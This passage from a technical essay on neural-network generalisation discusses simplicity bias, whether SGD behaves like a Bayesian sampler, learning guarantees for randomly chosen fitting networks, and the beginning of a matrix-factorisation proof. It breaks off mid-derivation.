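In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis looked for this pattern in a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs and one binary output. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so each function is a list of 128 binary outputs, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) such functions. The network could express almost all of them. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew between ten million and ten billion weight settings from several Gaussian and uniform distributions, and counted how often each function appeared.

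If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in ten billion draws would be about one in 7 × 10¹⁸. In fact, some functions appeared again and again. Their frequencies closely followed Zipf's law,

P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1 / (89r),

where r is a function's rank from most to least common. By this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, and the thousandth about 0.001%. If the law holds for all functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, though ten billion draws can confirm only the top ten or so. The choice of weight distribution made very little difference.

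To find out whether the common functions were simple, they wrote each function as a string of 128 bits, with the inputs in numerical order, and measured how well the string compresses. Their main measure was Lempel–Ziv complexity. The compression algorithm reads the string from one end and stores a new "word" whenever it meets a pattern that it cannot copy from earlier in the string. The complexity is

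K(f) = 7 × (words reading forwards + words reading backwards) / 2,

where 7 is the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. The two constant functions get a value of 7 by definition. A string with many repeated patterns needs few words and a random one needs many.

Every common function turned out to have low complexity. The results fitted a bound from earlier work on maps of many kinds, from RNA folding to option pricing:

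P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network but not on the function. Each increase of 1/a in complexity halves the highest probability that a function can have.

Such a bound should hold because any function that random weights often produce has a short description if the network itself does. Suppose f has a probability of 1/1,000. We could describe f by describing the network and the prior, then giving f's position in a list of all functions from most to least probable. At most 1,000 functions can be that probable, so the position takes only about ten bits.

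The bound is only an upper limit. It would hold even if every function were equally likely, so the evidence for simplicity bias has to come from the sampling. The bound also allows some simple functions to be rare. Parity, which outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, may be one of them. A very short program can compute it, but changing any single input changes the output, and standard networks have difficulty learning functions like this.

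For this reason, a commenter on the essay objected to describing the common functions as those with low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Chris Mingard, whose work the essay explains, agreed that this is not the best measure. Nobody can compute it in general, and the practical substitutes detect only certain kinds of regularity. Valle Pérez and colleagues tried several substitutes, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function and the function's sensitivity to changes in its inputs. All were correlated with probability, but a function that was simple by one measure was not always simple by another.

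When trained on part of a function's outputs, the seven-input network made more errors on the rest if the function was more complex. On truly random functions, it did no better than choosing at random among all functions that fit the training data, and sometimes did worse. This is expected, because any method gets exactly half of the unseen inputs right when averaged over every possible labelling of them, so a bias that helps on simple targets must hurt on others.

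### Whether training follows the volumes

This bias explains the behaviour of trained networks only if training tends to find the functions with large volumes, as claim (c) says. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared training with random sampling on the seven-input network. The two agreed closely under one prior, but much less well when the weights were drawn from a narrower distribution. In their larger networks, they also found that SGD ended with much smaller weights than those drawn from their prior, and they suggested that SGD might favour better solutions than random sampling does.

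Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made a much larger comparison of two probabilities for each function f, given a training set S:

- P_B(f|S) is the probability that a network computes f when we draw its weights at random and keep it only if it fits S. It equals P(f)/P(S) for functions that fit and zero for others, where P(S) is the total volume of the fitting solutions.
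- P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that SGD ends at f when training starts from random weights and stops after the first pass at which the network gets every training example right.

Guess and Check produces each function with probability P_B, so claim (c) implies that the two probabilities should be about equal. The functions all give the training images their correct labels, so they differ only in how they label the test images. In the main experiment, a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs learned to tell even from odd digits, using 10,000 MNIST images for training and 100 for testing. The test images can be labelled in 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) ways.

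To estimate P_SGD, they trained the network a million times from different starting weights and counted the functions. Guessing weights that fit 10,000 images would be hopeless, so they estimated P_B with a Gaussian process. In a very wide network with random weights, each output is the sum of a great many small contributions, and such sums follow a bell curve. At infinite width, the outputs y for any finite set of images have a joint probability density proportional to

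exp(−½ yᵀK⁻¹y),

where the matrix K records how strongly the outputs for each pair of images vary together. One can calculate K from the architecture and the prior. Standard algebra then gives the distribution of outputs on the test images, given those on the training images, and Mingard and colleagues drew a million labellings from it.

The two methods agreed closely. Both found the same 913 functions, which accounted for 97.7% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the Gaussian process's. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under each method, and the two probabilities for each function were usually within a factor of ten of each other.

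That agreement is impressive given that there are 10³⁰ possible functions, but any accurate classifier avoids nearly all of them. Only 166,751 make three errors or fewer. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were roughly independent, so much of the agreement arises because both methods tend to misclassify the same images.

Two methods can have similar accuracy but favour different functions. They also tested the neural tangent kernel, an idealised model of gradient descent in an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. Its error rate was 1.69%, between those of the Gaussian process and SGD, but the functions it found accounted for only 66% of SGD's probability. On this task, the Gaussian process, which models random sampling, predicted SGD's functions better than the neural tangent kernel did.

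The correlation also held for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, for film reviews and for a small set of radar measurements. It held with several variants of SGD too. On MNIST, it became stronger as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. This fits Pakman and colleagues' suggestion that architecture matters more when data are plentiful.

### Where the two probabilities differ

| Task and training method | Error after training | Error of the Gaussian process |
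|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SGD | 1.88% | 1.61% |
| MNIST, Adagrad, trained well past the first fit | 1.53% | 1.61% |
| Radar measurements, Adam | 4.59% | 5.41% |
| MNIST, 20% of training labels random | 13.4% | 5.80% |

Agreement was worst when a fifth of the training labels were random. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the Gaussian process's probability but only 24.3% of the trained networks' probability, and the trained networks made more than twice as many errors. Mingard and colleagues suggest informally that when the volumes of functions differ by many orders of magnitude, the functions with the largest volumes are likely to have the largest basins of attraction too, whatever the details of the search. Random labels make the volumes less unequal, so the details of the search matter more.

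Batch size also affected the results. With Adam and the standard classification loss, the error rate on MNIST was 1.13% with batches of 32 images and 2.67% with batches of 512. P_B does not depend on batch size, so it cannot match both error rates.

Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order. They distinguish explaining why large networks generalise at all from improving a network that already does. Guessing gives an error rate of 50%, so an architecture that brings it down to about 2% provides most of the possible improvement. But by the comparative standard for claim (a), a factor of 2.4 in the error rate is large, about the same as the largest ratio between typical and fully trained networks in Pakman and colleagues' experiments. The two groups' results conflict less than their conclusions do, because a bias can account for most of the improvement over guessing and still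 leave twice as many errors as good training.

Most of these runs stopped at the first fit, which may explain part of the disagreement with Peleg and Hein, who found that SGD moves away from typical solutions when it continues past that point. The Adagrad runs continued for 64 more passes and still agreed well with the Gaussian process, but they used 10,000 training images, while Peleg and Hein's further training used 16.

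The Gaussian process may also be a stricter sampler than Guess and Check. For the comparisons in the table, Mingard and colleagues labelled the two classes −1 and 1 and required outputs on the training images to be close to these values. Guess and Check accepts any output with the right sign, however small. A stricter standard of fit also seemed to favour typical networks in the density-of-states experiments.

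### The infinite-width objection

Pakman and colleagues object that the case for SGD as a Bayesian sampler depends on strong assumptions, such as infinite width, and does not apply directly to practical networks. The Gaussian process describes an infinitely wide network, so its agreement with SGD might not carry over to random sampling of the finite network that was trained.

Some evidence suggests that the approximation is good. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew ten million weight settings for a network with two hidden layers of 784 units and recorded how each one labelled ten MNIST images. The frequencies of the labellings agreed very closely with those from the Gaussian process. But if the approximation were wrong by 1% for each image, its error over 10,000 images could reach a factor of 10⁴³. Much of this error would cancel when comparing two functions that both fit the data, but we can't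 tell how much from a test on ten images. Mingard and colleagues also cite a 2020 study in which Wenzel and colleagues sampled networks of finite width and found larger differences from SGD.

For small networks, one can avoid the approximation. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, returned to functions of seven binary inputs and drew 100 million weight settings for a network of ten layers with 40 units each. This gave them P(K), the probability that random weights compute a function of complexity K. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. The chance that a random fitting network has complexity K should therefore be roughly proportional to

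P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m,

where ε(K) is the error rate of the best functions at that complexity. According to the 2023 preprint of this work, by Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, this prediction captured the main trends in the complexity of the functions that trained networks found. It did so across different targets and training-set sizes. The preprint also reports that P_B and P_SGD were close for individual functions on this task.

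This reply works for a network with 128 possible inputs. For image classifiers trained on thousands of examples, the comparison still depends on the approximation. The experiments that directly sampled finite image networks used fewer examples and gave conflicting results on whether trained networks do better.

### Making the bias weaker

If simplicity bias causes networks to generalise, weakening it should make them generalise worse. This was hard to test with ReLU networks because their bias hardly changes with the scale of the weights. Mingard and colleagues therefore used tanh units, which squeeze any input into the range from −1 to 1. When the random weights of a deep tanh network are large enough, the network becomes chaotic, meaning that each layer moves similar inputs further apart until their outputs are unrelated.

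They drew the weights from Gaussian distributions and varied the spread σ from 1 to 8. At σ = 1, the probabilities of different functions resembled those of a ReLU network. At σ = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But the average probability is only 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so each of the simplest functions has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Nearly all random draws gave complex functions because there are so many more of them.

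The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−aK + b), their total probability is

P(K) ≈ 2^K × 2^(−aK + b) = 2^((1−a)K + b).

When a = 1, the fall in each function's probability exactly cancels the growth in the number of functions, so random weights are about equally likely to produce any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat P(K) at σ = 1. If a is only slightly smaller, complex functions dominate. With a = 0.8, an increase of 100 in complexity makes the total probability about a million (2²⁰) times larger.

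They then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64, using 1,000 random starts for each target. On simple targets, the σ = 8 network made far more errors than the σ = 1 network. It tended to learn functions more complex than the target, while the σ = 1 network tended to learn simpler ones. On very complex targets, both did badly.

In another test, they discarded every network whose function exceeded a complexity limit. Raising the limit above the target's complexity hardly changed the error rate of the σ = 1 network, because it almost never expressed the more complex functions this allowed. The error rate of a learner that chose at random among the allowed functions that fit the training data grew in proportion to the limit. How many functions a network can express therefore matters much less when the network is strongly biased towards some of them.

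However, changing σ also changed the weights from which training started. Peleg and Hein's experiments showed that large starting weights can make SGD worse even when they have no effect on random sampling, so some of the extra errors at σ = 8 may come from the training process. But the prediction from the prior and the training data, which uses no information about gradient descent, followed the trained networks' behaviour at both values of σ.

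### Activation functions and the preferred level of complexity

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, varied the architecture itself. They gave networks random weights, calculated their outputs on a regular grid of inputs, and split the resulting pattern into waves of different frequencies. Their main measure of complexity was the average frequency,

C(f) = Σ k f̃(k) / Σ f̃(k),

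where f̃(k) is the strength of the wave with frequency k. A function that varies smoothly has a low value, and one that changes rapidly back and forth has a high value. Measures based on polynomials and on compression gave similar results.

ReLU networks with random weights nearly always computed functions of low complexity, whatever their depth or the scale of their weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose sharply as the networks became deeper or their weights larger. Residual connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, kept complexity low for every activation. Complexity increased when networks multiplied internal signals together, as the attention layers of transformers do.

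Width had no effect on complexity. This fits Peleg and Hein's finding that extra width neither helped nor harmed randomly sampled networks.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies, by making its weights the strengths of the individual waves. With random weights, its output looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was useless in practice. When they repeated Chiang and colleagues' random-sampling experiment, the original result held with a different loss function but not with this network. Claim (a) therefore holds only for architectures that give large volumes to suitable functions, not for all models with more weights than data.

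### Targets for which the same bias hurts

In one of Teney and colleagues' tasks, each input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15. The label depended on whether the remainder, after dividing their sum by M, was in the lower or upper half of the possible range. As the sum increases, the label switches about every five steps when M = 10 but every two when M = 4. The ReLU network learned the rule for M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 it failed on new inputs even though it could reach perfect accuracy on the training data.

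Teney and colleagues multiplied the input to each activation by a constant, which shifts the complexity the network is biased towards. With a suitable constant, some networks with other activations learned all three rules. Rules with faster switching needed larger constants. Some activations failed whatever the constant, so a network needs more than the right overall level of complexity.

We should expect random sampling to fail on the harder versions too, because nearly all of the volume of a ReLU network's weight space corresponds to smooth functions. The rule x³ + xy² + y in the grokking experiments was a similar case.

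A simple function can also be the wrong one. Teney and colleagues placed a coloured band beside images of handwritten digits. In the training data, the correct output was proportional to both the digit and the strength of the colour, so a network could fit the data using either. Networks biased towards low complexity used the colour, which is simpler. Networks biased towards intermediate complexity recognised the digits best, and those biased towards higher complexity did worse.

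### Volume as a consequence of simplicity bias

Whether a solution is "good" depends on the target, as the coloured digits show. Teney and colleagues used two test sets, one in which only the colour predicted the answer and one in which only the digit did. A network that relies on colour does well on the first and badly on the second, though its weights, its training data and the volume of its function are the same. So P(G | F), the share of fitting volume that generalises, could be high for one test set and low for the other.

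Because of this dependence, Pakman and colleagues argue that volume, as a basic explanation, is "either tautological or ill-defined". Without a specified target, no region of weight space is good or bad. Once we specify one, saying that good solutions fill most of the fitting volume only restates that randomly chosen fitting solutions generalise, which is what we wanted to explain.

They argue for treating volume as a consequence of simplicity bias. Random weights are more likely to compute simple functions. The training data rule out the functions that do not fit but leave the relative volumes of the others unchanged, since P_B(f|S) is proportional to P(f) for functions that fit. If the target is simple, and there are enough data to rule out most of the simple functions that disagree with it, most of the remaining volume belongs to functions close to the target. Learning theory can use the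 target's prior probability to derive a guarantee of this kind.

The charge of tautology applies to treating volume as the ultimate reason for generalisation. Claim (a) still has content, because experiments can show it to be false for a given task, as Peleg and Hein's did.

Simplicity bias avoids part of the problem, because P(f) depends only on the network and the prior, and one can measure it before choosing a target. But saying that networks favour simple functions is also circular if "simple" just means "common among random networks". Measures of compression and frequency give the word an independent meaning, though they sometimes disagree, and Valle Pérez and colleagues say it is an open question which of them best captures the regularities of real data. The bias also doesn't explain why so many real tasks have targets that these networks favour. Teney and colleagues suspect that part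 of the reason is that researchers kept components such as ReLUs because they worked well on real data.

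## Why a typical fitting network can generalise

The number of examples a random network must fit before it generalises depends on how fast the training data eliminate bad functions and how much volume the target function had at the start. It can't be predicted from a bias towards simple functions alone. The basic calculation dates from 1990, and proofs from 2024 turn it into guarantees for networks with far more weights than training examples.

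### Learning by elimination

*Network Generality, Training Required, and Precision Required* (1987) describes a hypothetical form of learning in which no weight changes. The learner tests a very large number of copies of a network, each with different weights, on the training examples and keeps those with the fewest errors. If the weights are drawn from the prior, the copies with no errors are a sample of typical fitting solutions.

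Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues (1990), in *Exhaustive Learning*, calculated how such a population improves. On average, each random example multiplies the volume at accuracy g by g, which is the same effect that sharpens the density curves as the training set grows. After m examples, the average volume left at accuracy g is therefore

g^m × (volume at accuracy g before training).

Suppose that 99% of the volume starts at 50% accuracy, 0.999% at 90% and only 0.001% at 100%. The formula then gives these shares among the networks that still fit:

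| Training examples | Share at 50% accuracy | Share at 90% | Share at 100% | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.999% | 0.001% | 50.4% |
| 10 | 21.7% | 78.1% | 0.2% | 81% |
| 30 | 0.0002% | 97.7% | 2.3% | 90% |
| 100 | Almost none | 2.6% | 97.4% | 99.7% |

The volume of perfect networks stays constant, so they come to dominate only because the other networks disappear, first those with chance-level accuracy and then those with 90% accuracy.

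The formula averages volumes over all possible training sets, but a learner has only one. In *Introduction to the Theory of Neural Computation*, Hertz, Krogh and Palmer (1991) assume that the total remaining volume is about the same for every likely training set. They expect this to hold while the training set is small compared with the number of possible inputs.

The formula can fail if a few functions hold most of the volume. Suppose all the volume at 90% accuracy belongs to a single function. That function fits all the examples in about 4% of training sets of size 30. The other 96% rule it out, and nearly all the remaining networks are perfect. The mean accuracy over training sets is then 99.6%, not the 90% that the formula predicts. If many functions with errors on different inputs share the volume, about 4% of it remains after training on almost any set, and the formula is accurate.

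How fast the mean error falls with the number of training examples, m, depends on the volume just below perfect accuracy. If no function has an accuracy between, say, 99% and 100%, the mean error eventually falls exponentially with m. Without such a gap, it falls roughly as 1/m. For example, if all accuracies from 0 to 100% have equal volume at the start, the mean error after m examples is 1/(m + 2).

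Schwartz and colleagues measured the starting distribution for small networks with binary weights by going through the possible weight settings. Hertz and colleagues report that the task was to detect two or more clumps in 9 to 11 input bits. The predicted learning curve had the same shape as the directly calculated one, including the exponential fall, though the numbers differed somewhat.

In *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?*, Cohn and Tesauro looked for the same two learning-curve shapes in networks trained by gradient descent. The error fell exponentially when the network had to decide whether more than half of 50 binary inputs were 1. It fell as 1/m when the inputs could be any number between 0 and 1 and the network had to decide whether their sum exceeded 25. The same contrast appeared in a harder pair of tasks where one extra input could reverse the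 answer.

A learning curve of the predicted shape is only weak evidence for claim (c), that training samples solutions by volume. Cohn and Tesauro also had preliminary evidence that the first task has no gap. They suggested that training might avoid nearly perfect solutions for some reason specific to the training process, or that the theory might not apply to gradient training at all.

### A guarantee from the target's volume

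Nobody can measure the full starting distribution for a large network. Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, and Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, need only one number from it. This is p, the probability that a single random draw computes exactly the target function. Their proofs follow Guess and Check:

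1. Draw a long list of random networks before seeing any data.
2. It takes about 1/p draws, on average, to reach a network that matches the target. That network fits any correctly labelled training set, so Guess and Check stops there or earlier.
3. Guess and Check therefore chooses from about 1/p candidates.
4. A candidate with an error rate above ε fits N random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is less than e^(−εN). The chance that any of the 1/p candidates does so is less than e^(−εN)/p.
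5. This chance is small once εN is well above log(1/p), so the error rate of the chosen network is very likely to be at most about log(1/p)/N.

Step 4 applies only if the candidate networks are fixed before anyone sees the training set. Otherwise, someone could design a network that fits those examples and fails on all others.

If p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the natural logarithm of 1/p is 69.3. The limit on the error rate is then about 6.9% with 1,000 examples and 0.69% with 10,000. The exact condition that Buzaglo and colleagues prove is

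N > [log(1/p) + 3 log(2/δ)] / ε,

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For 95% confidence, this raises the two limits to 8.0% and 0.80%. Guess and Check might need 10³⁰ draws to find such a network, but nobody has to run it. The proof uses it only to describe a random fitting solution.

The g^m formula leads to the same conclusion. The target's own volume p survives every training set, while the volume of networks with an error rate above ε shrinks, on average, to at most (1 − ε)^N. So the bad networks' expected share of the fitting volume is at most

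(1 − ε)^N / p.

This version doesn't need the remaining volume to be similar for every training set, because that volume can never fall below p. For p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10,000 examples, the expected share of the remaining volume with more than 5% error is below 10⁻¹⁹². With 1,000 examples, the formula gives no useful limit at 5% error, but the expected share with more than 10% error is below 10⁻¹⁵. These results are versions of claim (a), that most fitting volume generalises, and they use an absolute standard for generalising.

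Berchenko applies the argument to random logic circuits. Each circuit is a tree of AND and OR gates, and each end point of the tree is a randomly chosen input or its negation. If the smallest circuit for a target has L gates, a random tree computes that target with a probability of roughly (8n)^(−L) or more, where n is the number of inputs. The number of examples needed therefore grows with L, however large the random trees are.

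For black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels and a million examples, Berchenko estimates that the target could need around 350,000 gates. That estimate leaves out the constants in the proof. With those constants included, a guarantee of 90% accuracy allows only about 12,000 gates, which is still a large circuit.

### Narrow teachers and wide students

For neural networks, Buzaglo and colleagues assume that some narrow network, the teacher, gives the correct label for every input. The student is a wider network of the same depth, whose weights are redrawn at random until it fits the training set. Weights in both networks are quantised, so each can take only v values, one of which is zero. All values are equally likely in the student's prior.

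To find a lower limit on p, they count the student networks that contain a copy of the teacher. Let the student have d_l units in layer l and the teacher d*_l, with d_0 inputs for both. Then

log(1/p) ≤ Σ (d*_l × d_(l−1) + d*_l) log v,

where the sum runs over the layers. The formula charges only for the units that copy the teacher. Each of them needs the right value for its bias and for every incoming weight, including zeros on connections from surplus units in the layer below. The weights coming into the surplus units can take any value, because nothing the surplus units compute reaches the output.

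Surplus units cost even less if each unit also has an adjustable multiplier for its total input, as in networks with batch normalisation. Setting a unit's multiplier and bias to zero switches it off, provided that its activation function turns zero into zero. Both its incoming and its outgoing weights are then free. The limit becomes

log(1/p) ≤ Σ (d*_l × d*_(l−1) + 2d_l) log v.

In one example, the task has 100 inputs, the teacher has two hidden layers of 10 units, and the student has two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Each weight has four possible values. The table gives the number of examples needed to guarantee 5% error under four ways of counting.

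| What the guarantee counts | Weights or other values counted | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight in the student | 1,103,001 | 31 million |
| Copies of the teacher in a plain student | 12,021 | 333,000 |
| Copies of the teacher in a student with multipliers | 5,112 | 142,000 |
| Every weight in the teacher | 1,131 | 31,000 |

So 142,000 examples are enough to give a guarantee for a student with over a million weights, without any help from the training method. Doubling the width of its hidden layers to 2,000 nearly quadruples the number of weights, but raises the requirement only to about 253,000 examples, or 638,000 without multipliers. With 32-bit weights instead of two-bit ones, all the figures in the last column would be 16 times as large.

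These limits get worse as the student gets wider, but Peleg and Hein found that the wider networks they sampled generalised no worse. Both can be true because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the error and counts just one way of reproducing the teacher. However, a proof for matrix factorisation shows that width can make random sampling fail in some models.

The guarantee also depends on how weights encode functions. Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate this with programs written as strings of C bits, where the computer ignores everything after the first "END". As in the ten-weight example, short programs fill more of the space because the remaining bits can take any value. If the prior were instead uniform over strings that stop at "END", short programs would lose this advantage, and the number of examples needed would depend on the maximum length allowed rather than the length of the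 target program.

### Continuous weights

With continuous weights, a random draw has no chance of matching the teacher's weights exactly. Buzaglo and colleagues extend their result to two-layer networks by requiring a margin, so that a student whose weights point in nearly the same directions as the teacher's still labels the training examples the same way. For random Gaussian inputs, they found margins so small that the result was no better than the one for quantised weights.

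*Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* takes a different approach, for networks that predict numbers. It proves that almost every setting that fits the data exactly has zero test error once the number of examples reaches

(number of weights) − (dimension of the set of settings that compute the target) + 1.

Roughly speaking, each exact numerical answer gives one equation, which lowers the dimension of the set of weight settings that fit the data by one, until only the correct settings remain. In linear regression with k weights, only one setting is correct, so k + 1 examples are enough. In a wide network, the correct settings can form a high-dimensional set, so adding weights doesn't necessarily increase the number of examples needed.

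The result requires that the answers are free of noise, that some setting of the network computes the target exactly, and that the activation functions are smooth in a strict sense that excludes ReLUs. Class labels also carry much less information than exact numbers, because a label only places the output on one side of a boundary, which usually leaves the dimension of the fitting set unchanged.

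### The target's volume is unknown for real tasks

To use the guarantee on real images, we would need to know p or the size of the smallest teacher. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that no network had reached zero test error even on MNIST, so nobody knew how large a perfect teacher would have to be. They also extend the result to imperfect teachers, but the number of examples needed then grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

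They therefore started from the test error of real networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs, and calculated how small the teacher would have to be for the theorem to guarantee that error. For ResNet-18, which has about 30% test error, the teacher could have only an eighth as many channels in each layer and about 241,000 weights. For ResNet-50, with 25% error, it could have only a twentieth of the channels and about 159,000 weights. Networks of this size can compute complicated functions, but it is unclear whether any of them labels ImageNet correctly. Failing to find one by training would not settle the question, because training might miss a good setting of the weights.

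Replacing p with P(F), the probability that a random network fits the training set, avoids the need to assume a teacher. P(F) is at least as large as p, and a standard PAC-Bayes bound limits the average error of fitting networks to about log(1/P(F))/N. P(F) is roughly the product of the sampled networks' accuracies at all smaller training sizes, so an accuracy of 95% throughout would give a limit of 5.1%, close to the actual error of 5%. But this relationship also makes estimating P(F) for a large training set about as hard as measuring how well typical networks generalise.

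### Wrong labels

The argument changes when some training labels are wrong, because a network that fits them all can no longer match the true rule. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) studies this case for networks with binary weights. In its setup, a teacher network supplies the labels, and noise flips a fraction ε of them.

To fit N such labels, a student can use some of its units to copy the teacher and others to store which labels are wrong. Storing the flips takes about N × H(ε) bits, where

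H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

The probability that a random student fits is therefore at least about 2^(−N × H(ε)), ignoring smaller terms. Guess and Check then chooses from at most about 2^(N × H(ε)) candidates. A candidate with error rate e fits with probability (1 − e)^N, so candidates much worse than

e = 1 − 2^(−H(ε))

are unlikely to be among those that fit. If 10% of labels are wrong, H(ε) is 0.47 and the limit is about 28%. More data cannot bring it down to zero, because the number of flips to store grows as fast as the number of examples.

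Harel and colleagues prove that if the flips are independent of the inputs, the error of a typical fitting network approaches 2ε(1 − ε), or 18% when ε is 10%. A network would have this error if it disagreed with the teacher on 10% of new inputs and noise independently flipped 10% of the test labels. Its answer would be marked wrong when exactly one of these happened, which has a probability of 2 × 0.1 × 0.9. Even a perfect copy of the teacher would have 10% error on such a test, so fitting the noise adds only 8 percentage points. Researchers call this limited harm tempered overfitting.

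The theorem requires at least 16 layers, and some of them must have more than N^(3/4) units, where N is the number of examples. For 50,000 examples, that is over 3,300 units, not counting some additional factors. The total number of units must also be small compared with N, although the number of weights can be much larger. Harel and colleagues accept that these requirements may be impractical for real datasets.

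### Typical solutions and trained ones

All these theorems concern a network drawn at random from the fitting solutions. Training instead follows a path through weight space, and Hertz and colleagues warned in 1991 that a learning rule might favour some regions over others.

The guarantees could carry over to SGD even if training followed volume only loosely. Suppose SGD's chance of ending in any set of solutions were at most K times that set's share of the fitting volume. If bad solutions filled 10⁻¹⁹² of that volume, K could be as large as 10¹⁹⁰ and SGD would still end at a bad one at most 1% of the time. But the theorems don't limit K, and for a linear classifier K is infinite, because gradient descent tends towards a single direction, which has no volume. Buzaglo and colleagues leave open when practical training methods are biased towards the small region of bad solutions.

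The guarantees also don't rule out training that does much better than a typical solution. *How abundant are good interpolators?* (Chen and El Alaoui, 2026) compares the two for linear classifiers in d dimensions with n training examples, under two models of noisy data. It proves that when n/d is small enough, all but an exponentially small share of the classifiers that fit the training data have almost the same accuracy. In simulations with 3,000 dimensions and up to 3,000 examples, gradient descent and another optimisation method both clearly beat this typical accuracy at every training size.

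This may be because the 300 training inputs span only a tenth of the 3,000 dimensions, so most of the length of a random fitting classifier's weight vector lies in directions that the data do not constrain. Gradient descent that starts from zero stays within their span, because every step adds a combination of the training inputs.

Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney had earlier concluded that good classifiers are abundant in one of these models. Chen and El Alaoui traced the disagreement to an assumption that holds only if the two classes move further apart as the dimension grows. If the distance between the classes is fixed, classifiers as good as those from gradient descent are extremely rare.

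This is compatible with the guarantees for typical networks, which apply when there are many more examples. Chen and El Alaoui note that the theorem on noisy labels needs more examples than the fourth power of the number of units in the teacher, or roughly the square of its number of weights. In their own linear setting, that would mean about d² examples. They also find that gradient descent's advantage vanishes as n/d grows. Similarly, in the density-of-states measurements, the gap in percentage points generally narrowed with more data.

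For one kind of training there is a guarantee that doesn't require the final network to be typical. Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, studied gradient descent with very small steps and added random noise, together with a light penalty or limit on the weights. Given enough time, this process samples low-loss settings more often than high-loss ones, to a degree set by the amount of noise. They proved that, with probability 1 − δ, the gap between training and test error at any moment is at most about

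√[(β × L₀ + log(1/δ)) / N],

where L₀ is the average loss at the start and β is larger when there is less noise. The number of weights and the length of training don't appear.

With 50,000 examples, a starting loss of 0.69 and β = 500, the gap is at most about 8 percentage points with 95% confidence. At β = 50,000, which means less noise, the limit rises to 83 points, too high to be useful. The guarantee is therefore useful only when training is substantially noisy, and it doesn't ensure that a network trained with that much noise will fit its data.

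## Matrix factorisation: a proof that width defeats random sampling and depth rescues it

The guarantees for typical networks give conditions under which a random solution that fits the training data is good enough. Showing that gradient descent is sometimes necessary requires proving that it succeeds on some task where typical solutions fail. Alexander and colleagues proved this for matrix factorisation, in which a simplified kind of network learns a table of numbers.

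### Recovering a matrix from too few measurements

Suppose a matrix has rows (2, 4) and (3, ?), and each row is a multiple of the other. The missing entry must be 6. A non-zero matrix whose rows are all multiples of a single row has rank one, and the rank of any other matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. A rank-one 5 × 5 matrix has 25 entries but only nine degrees of freedom, so we can hope to recover it from fewer than 25 measurements if our method prefers low-rank matrices.

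In matrix sensing, each measurement of the unknown matrix W* is a weighted sum of its entries,

y_i = ⟨A_i, W*⟩,

where A_i is a known matrix of weights, and the brackets mean that we multiply matching entries and add up the results. If each measurement reveals a single entry, as in the example, the task is called matrix completion.

Alexander and colleagues represent the learned matrix as a product,

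W = W_d W_(d−1) ⋯ W_1.

The depth d is the number of matrices in the product. The width k is the size of the inner dimensions, so W_1 has k rows, W_d has k columns and the matrices between them are k × k. The entries of these matrices are the network's weights. Some versions apply an activation function to each entry between multiplications. The width is always large enough for W to have any rank, so the structure alone doesn't force W to have low rank.

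The training loss is the average of (⟨A_i, W⟩ − y_i)² over the measurements. In the main example, W* is a 5 × 5 matrix and there are 15 measurements. The measurements fix the matrix along 15 directions in 25-dimensional space and leave ten orthogonal directions free. The generalisation loss is the average squared error along those ten directions.

This is stricter than an ordinary test, which would use new random measurements. On average, 60% of a new measurement's squared length would lie in the directions already measured, and any network that fits the data gets that part right.

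### Why wide products learn nothing beyond the measurements

In the width theorem, the prior is symmetric around zero, such as a Gaussian or uniform distribution, with Kaiming scaling to keep the entries of W about the same size at every width. Guess and Check accepts any draw with a training loss below a fixed threshold ε. Alexander and colleagues prove that as the width grows,

P(generalisation loss < δ | training loss < ε) − P(generalisation loss < δ) → 0.

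The second probability describes a single random draw that ignores the data. In the limit, then, fitting the measurements gives no advantage in the unmeasured directions, and claim (a) fails by any standard that such a draw would usually fail to meet.

The proof is easiest to follow at depth two without an activation. Each entry of the product is a sum of k terms,

W_ij = a_i1 b_1j + a_i2 b_2j + ⋯ + a_ik b_kj,

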